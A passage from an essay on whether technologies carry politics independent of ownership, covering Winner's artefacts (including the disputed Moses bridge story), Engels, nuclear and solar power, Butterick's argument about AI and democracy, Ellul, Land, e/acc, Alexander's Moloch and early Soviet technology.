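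The essay *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?* objects that Feenberg gives no clear standard for deciding which changes make technology more democratic. For example, if the couriers in a delivery cooperative rewrote their dispatch app, they might share jobs more equally but make customers wait longer for their meals. Restaurants and residents disturbed by scooters at midnight might also want a say. Feenberg's principle that the people affected by the app should help design it does not settle how much each of them should count.

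## The view that some technologies require a particular political order: Winner

Panzieri, Noble and Feenberg expected a different society to redesign its machines, but redesign helps only where engineers have more than one way to build them. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) asked whether some technologies leave no such choice.

Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. He thought objects could be political in two ways. Sometimes a design settles a dispute in a community, and another design would have settled it differently. But some technologies seem to require a particular arrangement of power, or to be strongly compatible with one, however people design them. He called these "inherently political technologies" and found the claim that they exist much harder to assess. Later writers have often treated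 the two ideas as one. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to take over capitalism's machines, because new owners can eventually replace a bad design, but an inherently political technology would impose the same order on them too.

### Designs that settle a dispute

In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who manufactured harvesting machines in Chicago, spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his foundry. They were largely untested and made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. He gave them up after three years. By then unskilled men working the new machines had replaced the skilled moulders who organised the union, and the union was destroyed. Winner took the case from the historian Robert Ozanne. McCormick's machines had no technical advantages, whereas General Electric's managers could cite real ones for numerical control.

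The mechanical tomato harvester had no such motive behind it. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s onwards. It cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and, in later models, sorts it electronically. It does this in one pass through each row, where pickers used to make three or four. Because the machine handles fruit roughly, plant breeders supplied a tougher and less tasty tomato. Studies found that the harvester saved five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even though total production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

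Two researchers who studied the affair, William Friedland and Amy Barton, concluded that the machine's developers had not set out to concentrate the industry. Winner blamed public agricultural colleges for habitually working on the problems of big farms, so that "the technological deck has been stacked" before anyone invents anything. A legal-aid organisation sued the university for spending taxes on research that helped a few private interests. The university replied that this principle would rule out all research with a practical use. Labour policy also contributed. At the end of 1964 the United States closed the scheme under which growers had hired Mexican workers on temporary contracts, and the shortage of pickers gave growers a strong reason to mechanise quickly.

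Winner counted the harvester among the flexible technologies, since people could have built or arranged a similar machine with different results. A group of small growers might have shared one, for example. But he thought people have the most freedom when they first decide whether to adopt a technology and which features to give it. After that, their choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". He compared these early choices to passing a law or founding a state.

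That is discouraging for a society that hopes to inherit its technology, because others will always have made the first choices. Winner's own essay suggests that he put this too strongly, though, since it shows that later changes are possible if somebody pays for them. He noted that Americans had begun to rebuild buses, pavements and buildings for disabled people, whom earlier designers had simply neglected.

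### The evidence about the low bridges

Winner's most famous example, the low bridges that the planner Robert Moses put over Long Island's parkways, has the weakest evidence. Winner wrote that some of the roughly two hundred bridges had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall, and that Moses wanted to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from his park at Jones Beach.

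Winner relied on *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. *Robert Moses and the saga of the racist parkway bridges* (2021), a fact-check in the Washington Post, found that Caro's notes give only one source for the order to build the bridges low, Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers. Shapiro, who died in 1972, gave Caro a hundred hours of interviews on condition that nothing appeared while he was alive. Caro also quoted Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who noticed the low bridges decades later, measured one and drew his own conclusion. Other officials told Caro that black groups had trouble getting permits for chartered buses, so the case that Moses discriminated at Jones Beach does not depend on the bridges.

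The German sociologist Bernward Joerges attacked the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He pointed out that American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them off. Higher bridges would have cost much more, and people could reach the Long Island beaches by other routes. Joerges still called Moses "an undemocratic scoundrel". The historian Kenneth Jackson told the Post's fact-checker that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges had attributed their height to cost. A surviving 1937 bus timetable for Jones Beach disproves the popular version of the story, in which no bus could get there, but Caro had claimed only that buses had to take slow local roads.

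According to Joerges, the British sociologist Steve Woolgar made a more general objection in 1991, that Winner treated one effect of the bridges as definite when what a technology does is always open to dispute. Woolgar and Cooper replied to Joerges in the same journal issue with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999), which classed the bridge story among "urban legends". According to a message on the historians' mailing list SIGCIS, some readers thought Woolgar and Cooper had abandoned the duty to find out what happened, while others welcomed the reminder that "smoking guns" are rare.

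Some of what happened can still be checked by measurement. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University who had doubted the story, compared Moses's Southern State Parkway with three slightly earlier roads. The blogger David Braverman quotes his results in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (2017).

| Parkway | Bridges measured | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|
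| Saw Mill River | 6 | 3.13 m (10 ft 3 in) |
| Hutchinson River | 7 | 3.08 m (10 ft 1 in) |
| Bronx River | 7 | 2.94 m (9 ft 8 in) |
| Southern State (eastbound) | 20 | 2.73 m (9 ft 0 in) |

Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth. Moses's bridges were clearly lower than the ones he copied, and NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that four of them had less than eight feet of clearance. But the historian Peter Shulman told the Post that a modern bus is about 9 feet 10 inches tall and needs extra clearance, so it could hardly have used the older parkways either. If buses were twelve feet tall, as Winner wrote, they would have hit the average bridge on each of the four roads.

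Campanella also accepts that the early parkways banned buses for reasons unrelated to race, so low bridges would have mattered only if someone later lifted the ban. In Caro's book, Shapiro recalls Moses addressing that possibility by remarking that legislation can always be changed but a bridge is hard to tear down. The measurements are consistent with Shapiro's story but don't prove it, and the story still depends on his memory alone.

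Winner repeated the story in the preface to a new edition of his book *The Whale and the Reactor* (2020), but he did not answer Joerges and made it less accurate. He placed the bridges on the Long Island Expressway, which is a different road. He also described Koppelman as an associate of Moses who remembered the plan, whereas Caro had presented him as a planner who worked it out with a yardstick. Winner added that, whatever people think of the bridges, they can inspire a search for other political artefacts. That is true, but a doubtful example can also lead people to see plots where there were none.

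If the story about the bridges is false, Winner loses his most vivid example of one official using construction to impose a social order. He still has the foundry and the harvester, which don't depend on Caro's account. His argument about inherently political technologies is also unaffected, because he never counted the bridges among them, and they could have been built high enough for buses to pass.

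### What Engels thought a factory requires

Claims that a technology is inherently political can differ in strength. A technology may *require* certain social conditions, as a car requires wheels, or it may only be *strongly compatible* with them. Winner also distinguished conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. The claim that a ship at sea needs a captain concerns a requirement on board the ship, while the claim that solar panels go well with democracy concerns only compatibility with the wider society.

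Winner turned to "On Authority" for the strict claim about conditions inside a system. Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels wrote this short essay in 1872 against anarchists who wanted to abolish all authority. Engels asked them to suppose that the revolution had already happened and the workers owned the mills. Cotton would still pass through a series of operations in different rooms, all driven by one steam engine, so everyone would have to work while the engine ran. He made the same point about railways and ships, and concluded that the machinery of a big factory is "much more despotic than the small capitalists who employ workers". Engels attributed this despotism to steam power and expected it to survive any change of owner, whereas Panzieri later attributed it to capital. Winner noted that Engels's argument is hard to reconcile with the first volume of *Capital*, where Marx expected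 modern industry to free workers from a lifetime spent on one small task.

Engels proved less than his language suggests. He used "authority" so broadly that it covered a majority vote among the workers, since the outvoted minority must still comply. The mill, like the couriers' app, needs a common timetable, but it doesn't need a particular kind of boss to write it, and the boss is what most people who dislike factory discipline object to.

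The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that railways could run safely and regularly only with a hierarchy of salaried managers, and that traditional family firms could not cope. Winner replied that such evidence shows that large systems are highly compatible with hierarchy, not that they need it. He mentioned worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and assembly teams in Swedish car factories as possible counterexamples, but did not try to settle the matter. He thought facts alone could not settle it, because people also have to decide how much efficiency they would give up so that workers have a say. In practice, people seldom get that far, because somebody says "that's no way to run a railroad" and the moral argument starts to look childish. Fisher saw the same kind of dismissal in the claim that keeping coal mines open was not economically realistic, though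 Winner associated it with complex technology under any owner.

### The bomb and the reactor

Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb. Because it is so lethal, the people who keep it need a rigid, centralised chain of command that shuts out anything unpredictable. He believed this was true under every kind of government, and that democracies had to work to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading to the rest of the state. Counterexamples are hard to find, since every nuclear-armed country keeps its weapons under tight central control. But the bomb does not determine whether an elected president or a hereditary dictator heads the chain of command, or whether the country's factories are privately owned.

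Winner thought nuclear power could have wider social effects. In 1980 many experts expected uranium to run short. The industry could also use plutonium, a by-product of reactors, as fuel, but a thief could use it in a weapon. Winner feared that governments would respond with background checks, informers, wiretapping and even martial law, affecting ordinary citizens as well as workers in the industry. He drew on a 1975 study by the lawyer Russell Ayres, who argued that after a theft the case for "turning the country upside down to get it back would be overwhelming". On this argument, each measure would seem reasonable once the plutonium existed, even if nobody wanted a police state.

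The prediction has come true only in part. Uranium did not run out, and most countries never recycled plutonium on a large scale. France did, and it has used recycled plutonium in some of its reactors since 1987. It also gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. The environmentalist Denis Hayes, whom Winner quotes, suggested in 1977 that a country could safely rely on nuclear power as its main source of energy "only in a totalitarian state", but France still changes its government by election. However, France launched its large reactor programme in 1974 without a vote in parliament, and Britain guards its civil nuclear sites with armed officers, although most British police carry no guns. Strict security seems unavoidable inside the industry, but it has not spread to society as a whole.

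Nuclear power has also worked under very different owners. Private utilities run most American reactors under a public regulator, a state-owned company runs the French ones, and ministries ran those of the Soviet Union, where officials at first concealed the Chernobyl accident. Some countries have rejected or abandoned it. Austrian voters refused in 1978 to let a finished plant open, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Nuclear industries all depend on large organisations with specialist staff, guards and a good deal of secrecy, so a village cooperative cannot run a reactor. Within that limit, a country with nuclear power can be capitalist or socialist, and it may or may not be democratic.

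Supporters of solar power in the 1970s hoped for the opposite effect. They argued that it made most sense to build solar equipment in small, scattered units, which local communities could understand and control. Winner was sceptical, and expected the results to depend on the "specific configurations of both hardware and the social institutions" people created. His scepticism proved justified. The same panel works on a farmhouse roof or in a desert plant covering many square kilometres, and the big plant usually makes cheaper electricity. Gulf monarchies have built some of the largest plants, and Chinese factories make most of the world's panels. A household with panels also needs a battery, or a grid that somebody else runs, to have electricity after sunset. Solar power therefore does little to bring about local control, but it does make it possible, since a family or village can own a useful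 solar array and could never own a reactor.

Winner judged solar and nuclear power by different standards. He thought solar power's effects on society would depend on institutions, but that advocates of nuclear power were "dead wrong" to think better design could fix its social effects. The French and Austrian cases suggest that institutions matter a great deal for both.

### Algorithms that keep changing

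Fox and Cressman's *Arrangements of Power* (2026) collects new essays on Winner's legacy. In the first chapter, *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (2026), the philosophers Anthony Longo and Mark Coeckelbergh argue that scholars have taken too narrow a lesson from Winner's 1980 essay, studying what single objects do to people and neglecting how objects make up the world in which politics takes place. Longo and Coeckelbergh draw on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who compared the world of shared things to a table that both connects and separates the people sitting round it. On this reading, a bridge that keeps out buses also helps create a setting in which segregation becomes a normal way of life.

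They retell the story of the bridges as fact and don't mention that it is disputed. They also write that, in Winner's account, the bridges "require" certain political relationships, but Winner said this only of inherently political technologies.

Longo and Coeckelbergh's comparison with social media is more useful. A bridge can discriminate consistently for decades because it stays the same. TikTok's recommendation software keeps adjusting to what users watch, so its effects shift and the users help to produce them. Longo and Coeckelbergh accept that platforms also have stable features, such as moderation policies, but they think the constant adjustment matters more. They conclude that such algorithms have politics in a different way from bridges. New owners could change a ranking system much faster than a road, but they couldn't learn what it favours from a blueprint, and they would have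 to keep checking after they had changed it.

### Butterick on artificial intelligence

In *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026), Matthew Butterick calls AI an inherently political technology. Butterick is an American designer, programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies. He thinks AI could end liberal democracy, by which he means majority rule limited by individual rights and the separation of powers. He argues that the damage would come from AI working as intended, even if nobody used it maliciously.

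He begins from the idea that ordinary people have political power partly because employers need their work and governments need their taxes. By his figures, the United States government got 48 per cent of its revenue from income taxes and 36 per cent from payroll taxes in 2023. He argues that AI companies are mainly selling the replacement of labour. If they succeed, workers can no longer threaten to withhold their work, and the government loses revenue just when more people need its help. He sees this as speeding up an older trend, since the figures he cites show American productivity growing by 74 per cent after 1973 and wages by only 9 per cent.

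Butterick grants that people may be materially better off. He expects AI companies to hand out cheap or free goods and services ("goodies"), but thinks this would make the political problem worse because people would come to depend on the companies and side with them against the government. They would also lose legal protection, since the American constitution forbids the government from stopping people's unemployment benefits for criticising it, but a company could cut off its critics. He admits that workers forced concessions from industry in the past, but industry still needed them then.

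Since no country has yet gone through this, Butterick looks at states that depend on oil revenue. A government with enough of it does not need to tax its people, so it has less reason to answer to them. The Gulf monarchies offer their citizens generous benefits and low taxes, but no democracy. Venezuela was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s. Hugo Chávez, elected president in 1998, then spent oil money on popular social programmes and used the resulting support to take control of the courts and end term limits.

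Norway is a difficult case for this argument because it was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, with more than $2 trillion saved in a public fund. Butterick replies that Norway has suffered too, citing loose public spending, school dropouts and unemployment, but none of these is a loss of democracy. Pensioners also cast doubt on the argument, because they sell little or no labour yet have great influence in most democracies through their votes. But most other adults in their societies work, so pensioners show only that people can lose economic leverage without immediately losing political power.

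Butterick has not shown that AI is inherently political in Winner's strict sense. He illustrates the idea with the tomato harvester, which Winner considered flexible. More importantly, most steps in his argument depend on who owns AI, since they involve private companies collecting the profits, distributing the benefits and resisting taxation. Winner wrote that in the truly inherent cases no social system, "capitalist or socialist", could significantly change the political effects. If different ownership or higher taxes could prevent the harm, AI is at most strongly compatible with rule by a few.

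However, Butterick's examples make public ownership look less safe than this suggests, because they include Venezuela and the Gulf states, whose governments own their oil. A state that owned the AI systems and no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would have the same reason to ignore those citizens as a private company would.

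## The view that technology follows its own course: Ellul and Land

Butterick worried about who would own AI, which assumes that its owners would control it. Jacques Ellul and Nick Land thought that nobody, including its owners, controls modern technology. Governments and companies develop it, but on this view other people in their place would have done much the same. But Ellul thought capitalism got in the way of technical progress, while Land thought the two were a single process.

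### Ellul on technique

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) used the word "technique" for all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that are the most efficient available at the time. Technique includes machines and assembly lines, but also filing systems and propaganda campaigns based on psychological research. In his foreword to the American edition, the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the result as a civilisation seeking "continually improved means to carelessly examined ends".

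Ellul argued that people do not really choose between such methods. Once engineers have measured two methods and found that one works better, adopting it is no more a personal decision than recognising that 4 is greater than 3, and he wrote that a machine could do it. He called this the automatism of technical choice. He thought efficient methods also drive out tradition and individual talent. In his view, Lenin had turned politics into a technique, so even a mediocre politician could get decent results by following the method. People who refuse the efficient method keep their freedom to choose, but they lose to those who give up that freedom for a chance to win.

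The comparison with 3 and 4 works only if everyone measures success on the same scale. Ellul mentioned firms that had concentrated production in huge plants and then tried to disperse it, and others that gave up high output for steadier output. He counted both changes as improvements in method. But somebody had to decide, without a measurement that could settle it, that steadiness mattered more than volume. Similarly, the couriers' dispatch app picks the lowest score automatically, but only after someone has chosen the three constants.

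Ellul could reply that nearly all modern people put output ahead of other goals. That claim is plausible, but it concerns what people value now, and their values could change. Ellul partly accepted this in his foreword to the American edition, where he wrote that he was describing what would happen if people failed to assert themselves.

He also thought that technique grows by itself, because each new method creates problems that only another method can solve. Waste-disposal units in kitchen sinks made housework easier but polluted rivers, so engineers had to find a way to add oxygen to the water to help bacteria break down the waste. Methods also combine. Ten methods make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of methods, although most pairs will be useless. Ellul concluded that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and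 tends to speed up.

Ellul noted that physicists in several countries had reached almost the same point in atomic research by 1939, which he took as evidence that individuals matter little. This suggests that somebody would soon have made the discoveries anyway, but it doesn't show that somebody would have built the bomb. Only the United States had one by 1945, after its government had spent about $2 billion. Ellul attributed the difference to circumstances such as invasion and shortages of material, but Germany's leaders also decided in 1942 not to attempt a crash programme.

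### Why Ellul thought socialism would change little

Communists argued that capitalism holds technology back, and Ellul agreed. A firm that has bought an expensive machine wants it to pay for itself before a better one replaces it. Some companies bought the patents for new machines so that nobody would use them. Marx called such restraints fetters. Ellul expected technical progress to crush capitalism eventually.

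Ellul disagreed with Marxists about what would follow if capitalism no longer held technology back. Their criticism assumed that a society should adopt every technical advance, and Ellul thought people in capitalist countries believed this too. His example was a union leader who caused an outcry during a recession by calling productivity "a social scourge". If both sides treat technical progress as the one thing nobody may question, then removing capitalism's limits on technique lets it develop unchecked without making anybody freer, since a socialist factory would still time its workers and a socialist state would still need propaganda.

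Ellul also rejected the view, which Pitt later defended, that only the use of technology is good or bad. He conceded that a man can kill his neighbour with a car, but called this a crime rather than a use of the car. He was interested in how methods depend on one another. The American historian Lewis Mumford had admired the modern printing press and despised the newspapers it printed. Ellul replied that the crude newspapers were part of the same system as the press, because they gave people an outlet for the frustrations of living among machines. On his account, a technology can easily move from a capitalist country to a socialist one, but only because both countries already live by technique.

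Ellul's forecasts have not held up well. Capitalism outlived the Soviet Union, and although Merton, summarizing the book, writes that a country has no effective alternative to economic planning once technique has developed far enough, from the 1980s many governments sold state industries and relied more on markets. A defender of Ellul could answer that large companies plan in great detail, as Panzieri observed, and that the Soviet Union lost because it fell behind technically. This is a reasonable explanation, but the theory could also have explained the fall of capitalism, so we learn little about either system from it.

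The German philosopher Martin Heidegger made a related claim in "The Question Concerning Technology", published in the same year as Ellul's book. He wrote that the essence of technology is nothing technological, meaning that modern technology depends on a way of seeing the world in which everything appears as stock for people to order and keep on call. The engineers of a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, for example, see the river as a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger called this outlook *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". A change of owner would not alter it, and in lectures in 1935 he had already called Russia and America metaphysically the same. Marcuse, who had studied with him, adopted much of this diagnosis. Heidegger's claim is hard to test, because almost any practical activity can count as an example of this outlook.

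### Land's feedback loop

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998. He took his main idea from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. In negative feedback, a system corrects its own errors. If a room is four degrees too cold and the thermostat halves the gap every ten minutes, the gap shrinks to two degrees, then one, then half. In positive feedback, each change causes more change in the same direction. A firm that earns 10 per cent a year on its capital and reinvests all its earnings will double in size in a little over seven years, and double again in the same time.

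In his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop between commerce and industry. For example, a mill owner sells cloth at a profit and buys better looms. The looms make cloth cheaper, more people buy it, and the profits pay for even better looms. Competitors have to do the same or close. Land thinks this loop has no purpose except its own growth, and he writes that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

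Land had already put this more dramatically in "Machinic Desire" (1993), reprinted in *Fanged Noumena*, which opens with the artificial humans of the film *Blade Runner*. He wrote that what people see as the history of capitalism is really "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". In his account, this intelligence has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity, and it does so through people's desires. Shoppers always want more, and a businessman with $10 billion tries to double it, although he could hardly need the money. Land thought this had little to do with personal greed. He saw such people as working parts of a process that would eventually run on machines alone.

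The phrase "from the future" is the hardest part to accept. The journalist d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, calls Land's understanding of time "near-mystical", because it has later events causing earlier ones. Ordinary finance has a less extreme version, in which expectations held in the present help to shape the future. A company's share price depends partly on the profits investors expect in ten years' time, and the money the company raises at that price may help to produce those profits.

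Land's essay also contradicts Marx's distinction between productive forces and relations of production. Land thought markets were part of the productive machinery, and removing them from an economy would be like trying to free a worker's mind by cutting out his cortex. He therefore wanted markets to spread without restraint. He was building on *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push its movement further.

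In his 2017 essay, Land dismisses left-wing accelerationism by calling its distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial". He argues that anything able to keep social acceleration going must, by its nature, be capital, which makes his conclusion true by definition. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 without any private firms. Land would have to say either that this was not technological acceleration or that the Soviet space programme was capital. Neither answer helps to establish whether a society without private owners can develop technology quickly.

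Land also argues that events now move too fast for societies to make decisions about them. Yet in 2008 several governments arranged bank rescues within weeks. Governments are often slow to regulate technology, but this may be because powerful people oppose regulation or because officials do not see the need. Land's 1993 claim that public institutions no longer seriously competed with private ones has also held up poorly, since governments in most rich countries still spend more than a third of national income.

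### What Fisher took from Land

Fisher valued Land as an opponent who had seen the left's situation clearly. Xenogothic's *Accelerationism and Acid Communism* quotes Fisher's advice that the left should treat Land's texts as more than "anti-Marxist trollbait". Fisher thought the texts described the conditions in which any political movement now had to work: technology had entered daily life and even the body, public relations was everywhere, and finance dominated governments. He also thought they exposed a contradiction on the radical left, which was officially committed to revolution but conservative in its politics and artistic tastes.

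Fisher rejected Land's belief that capital and technology were one process. In *Terminator vs Avatar*, he argued that Land had kept only half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory, the claim that capitalism breaks up old ways of life. Land had left out their claim that capitalism also keeps reviving things like the family and the nation to hold society together. Fisher added that near-monopolies such as Microsoft and Walmart dominate actual capitalism and restrict markets. If capital holds some technologies back, as both Ellul and Fisher believed, then it cannot be identical with technological progress. Fisher's hope of keeping some of capitalism's technology depended on this distinction.

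### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, turned a theory like Land's into advice for investors and engineers. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, it began with a tweet in May 2022 from a user called Beff Jezos. He was later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and entrepreneur. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) based the movement on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They started from Jeremy England's argument that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and uses more of that energy. They saw life as one result of this tendency and thought that civilisation should follow it further.

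In practice this meant putting money into technology companies. Mother Jones quotes a post by Jezos that called giving to charity "a waste", because a charity does not grow on its own the way a corporation does. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, made a similar case in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, the manifesto calls for a deliberate effort to ensure that "the techno-capital upward spiral continues forever".

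The physics does not support the programme, because England's theory describes what matter tends to do under certain conditions and does not imply that people should help. The programme also fits poorly with Land's view that the process is beyond human control. If nobody could stop it, regulation would make no difference and there would be no need to campaign against it. Supporters of e/acc who fear regulation evidently believe that governments can slow technology down.

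### Alexander on competition of any kind

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had been reading Land when he wrote *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a long essay about why societies do things that almost nobody in them wants. He took the title from "Howl", a poem in which Allen Ginsberg blames the horrors of modern life on Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Many readers take Moloch to stand for capitalism, and Alexander thought capitalism was a big part of it. But he used the name for any competition that pushes people into choices that leave all of them worse off, which also includes arms races and population growth that outruns the food supply.

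One example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company. A farm in clean water makes $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. If all thousand pollute, nobody makes any profit. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If *n* farms are running without filters, then

profit with a filter = 700 − *n*

profit without a filter = 1,000 − *n*

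| Farms without filters | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Total for the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

An owner who switches off a filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to the extra pollution, so he gains $299 however many others have done the same. But the other 999 farms lose $1 each, which leaves the farms together $700 a month poorer. Every owner can see that they will all be worse off if everyone does this, and each still has a reason to do it. A voluntary agreement does not help, because each owner does best by breaking it while everyone else keeps to it.

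The problem in the example arises because a thousand people decide separately, and it does not depend on private property. A thousand cooperatives would face the same temptation, and so would a thousand state farms whose managers' bonuses depended on their own farm's results. A single owner of the whole lake, whether a government or a monopolist, would install all the filters. A fine of $300 a month for running without a filter would also solve the problem, since an owner who switched off the filter would then lose $1. Alexander himself used the story to argue against libertarians, who want governments to leave markets alone.

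Alexander's general claim is more pessimistic. He argued that whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something else they value, those who do so prosper and the rest copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone has lost what they gave up and nobody is ahead. Spare resources, physical limits and cooperation hold this process back for now. He doubted that a well-governed society could escape alone, because less scrupulous rivals would outcompete it. He hoped for a "Gardener", a power strong enough to protect human values from competition everywhere, and thought a superintelligent AI might become one. Land would have welcomed the victory of competition that Alexander wanted to prevent.

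Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that people are less selfish than this and usually deal with one another more than once. Suppose the other fish farmers would all switch off their filters a month after Steve did. Steve would make $999 in the first month and nothing afterwards, instead of $700 every month, so he would do better to keep his filter on. The threat works only if the others can see what he is doing and would carry it out, which is easier among five farms than among a thousand. Nintil adds that firms often merge or form cartels to avoid ruinous competition, and workers form unions. Another example is population. For most of history, more food meant more people, but in many rich countries women now have fewer than two children on average, although no authority ordered them to. Alexander could answer that this is a temporary result of plenty, but he gave no date for its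 end, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

### What would count against autonomy?

Many countries have banned human cloning, and some have given up nuclear power. The Amish in the United States decide as communities which modern devices to accept, and their numbers are growing quickly. These cases count against the view that technology follows its own course, which implies that no society could refuse a useful technique for long without suffering badly for it.

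Ellul had two ways of explaining such cases. He claimed that progress was irreversible only for technique as a whole, so the loss of a single technology would not count against his theory. He also held that people who abandon a method have found it inefficient from some other point of view. By that reasoning, even a ban on cloning could count as an efficient way of avoiding public anger. Together, these explanations make his theory almost impossible to disprove.

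Ellul did think that one civilisation, the ancient Greeks, had deliberately limited technique to modest methods that met material needs, because they valued self-control. The Greeks built more machinery than this suggests, including the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device for predicting the positions of the sun and moon. But if Ellul was even partly right, a whole society can limit technique on purpose, and he needs to explain why a modern one could not.

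His reason was that its rivals would defeat it. Critics usually answer examples of restraint in the same way, by saying that restraint lasts only while competitors hold back too. The Amish can do without modern weapons because the United States Army has them. Ellul quoted Hitler's remark that an enemy must learn to fight poison gas with poison gas. But the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War hardly used gas in battle. Both sides had large stocks, but each feared that the other would retaliate. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia a few years earlier, against an army that could not reply in kind.

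The gas example supports the reply, but it also shows that rivals can hold back for years, even in a war, if each can detect and punish a breach. Whether they can do this depends on the technology. Inspectors can find a nuclear reactor more easily than a computer program, and a country that expects a decisive advantage from moving first may not care about punishment afterwards. Researchers have formally modeled such a race in AI.

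The reply also weakens the claim that technology develops by itself. If a society must adopt a technique to avoid defeat by its rivals, the pressure comes from the rivals, and an agreement with them could remove it. Much the same is true of Land's loop, since a mill owner without competitors could stop buying new looms and live on the profits. Alexander's account is the most useful of the three because it identifies who is competing and what would change their incentives. It also implies that changing ownership within one country may not remove the pressure. The Soviet Union abolished competition between private firms, but its government still had to compete with the United States and chose many of its technologies to do so.

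## What socialist states and public projects built

If private owners' priorities shape machines, then countries and institutions with other owners should have built different ones. The Soviet Union is the obvious case to examine, though a poor test. For most of its history, the state owned nearly all productive property and few enterprises depended on profit to survive. But a good test would need a society with different owners, enough wealth to develop its own technology, and no stronger rival to catch up with, and no such society has existed.

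Soviet planners bought or copied Western designs for much of their industry. The steelworks at Magnitogorsk followed the model of an American plant in Gary, Indiana. Ford helped set up a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod under a 1929 contract, and at the end of the 1960s the government chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of relying on Soviet designs. The borrowed designs worked, which is evidence that technology developed under capitalism can be used under another system, but they don't show what socialists would have designed for themselves. The arms race distorted much of the rest of Soviet industry. By most Western estimates, the military took more than a tenth of Soviet national income in the 1970s and 1980s. Some Marxists argue that the Soviet Union was "state capitalist", which would clear socialism of blame for Soviet failures but leave very few examples of socialism to study.

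The cases below test different things. Soviet Taylorism shows what happened when a new owner adopted a capitalist method. The computer network OGAS and the Chernobyl reactor show what Soviet engineers designed when they were not simply copying. The Aral Sea and the Biopreparat weapons programme test whether harms people often blame on profit stop when profit is not the motive. Chile's Project Cybersyn and the Lucas Aerospace workers' plan were deliberate attempts to design differently, but a coup ended Cybersyn and the Lucas plan never went into production. Today's artificial intelligence allows only a narrower comparison between private and public developers, all working in economies full of private firms.

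### Taylor's methods in Moscow

Lenin called for adapting Taylor's system, and Aleksei Gastev took up the call enthusiastically. Gastev, a metalworker, trade unionist and poet, founded the Central Institute of Labour in Moscow in 1920. His staff attached small lamps to workers' hands and photographed them, so that each hammer blow left a curve of light the staff could study to correct the movement. Beginners held a hammer that a machine moved in the right rhythm until they could keep the rhythm alone. The courses took months instead of the years an apprenticeship had taken, and by 1938 they had trained about half a million workers.

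Gastev hoped for more than quick training. In 1919 he had looked forward to a working class so uniform that letters or numbers could replace people's names. Other communists objected, including Platon Kerzhentsev, who thought Gastev was imposing efficiency from above. In 1923 Kerzhentsev founded the Time League, whose members were to record and improve their own use of time, but it lasted only a few years.

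In August 1935 the miner Alexei Stakhanov cut 102 tonnes of coal in one shift, about fourteen times his quota, while helpers propped up the roof behind him. The government made him a national hero and raised quotas across industry the next year. The secret police arrested Gastev in 1938 and shot him in 1939.

Panzieri would have expected most of this, since he thought a method for moving decisions from workers to planners would go on doing so under any owner. But Soviet factories were usually short of workers, and managers who could not easily replace people often let them work slowly, overlooked absences or adjusted the figures. The historian Donald Filtzer argued that Soviet workers thereby kept some control over their pace, even without independent unions. The effect of the same method depended partly on what happened to workers who ignored it, and Soviet managers generally could not threaten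 them with unemployment as American managers could.

### A network for the planned economy

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, wanted to run the Soviet economy through a computer network. From 1962 he worked on a plan for the All-State Automated System, or OGAS. A centre in Moscow would connect over telephone lines to as many as 200 computer centres in large cities, which would connect to about 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. If a tractor factory ran short of steel, planners could see it at once and redirect a delivery, instead of finding out from a report months later. An early version of the plan would also have replaced cash with electronic payments. Glushkov estimated that the system would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years. In October 1970 the country's leaders declined to fund it in full.

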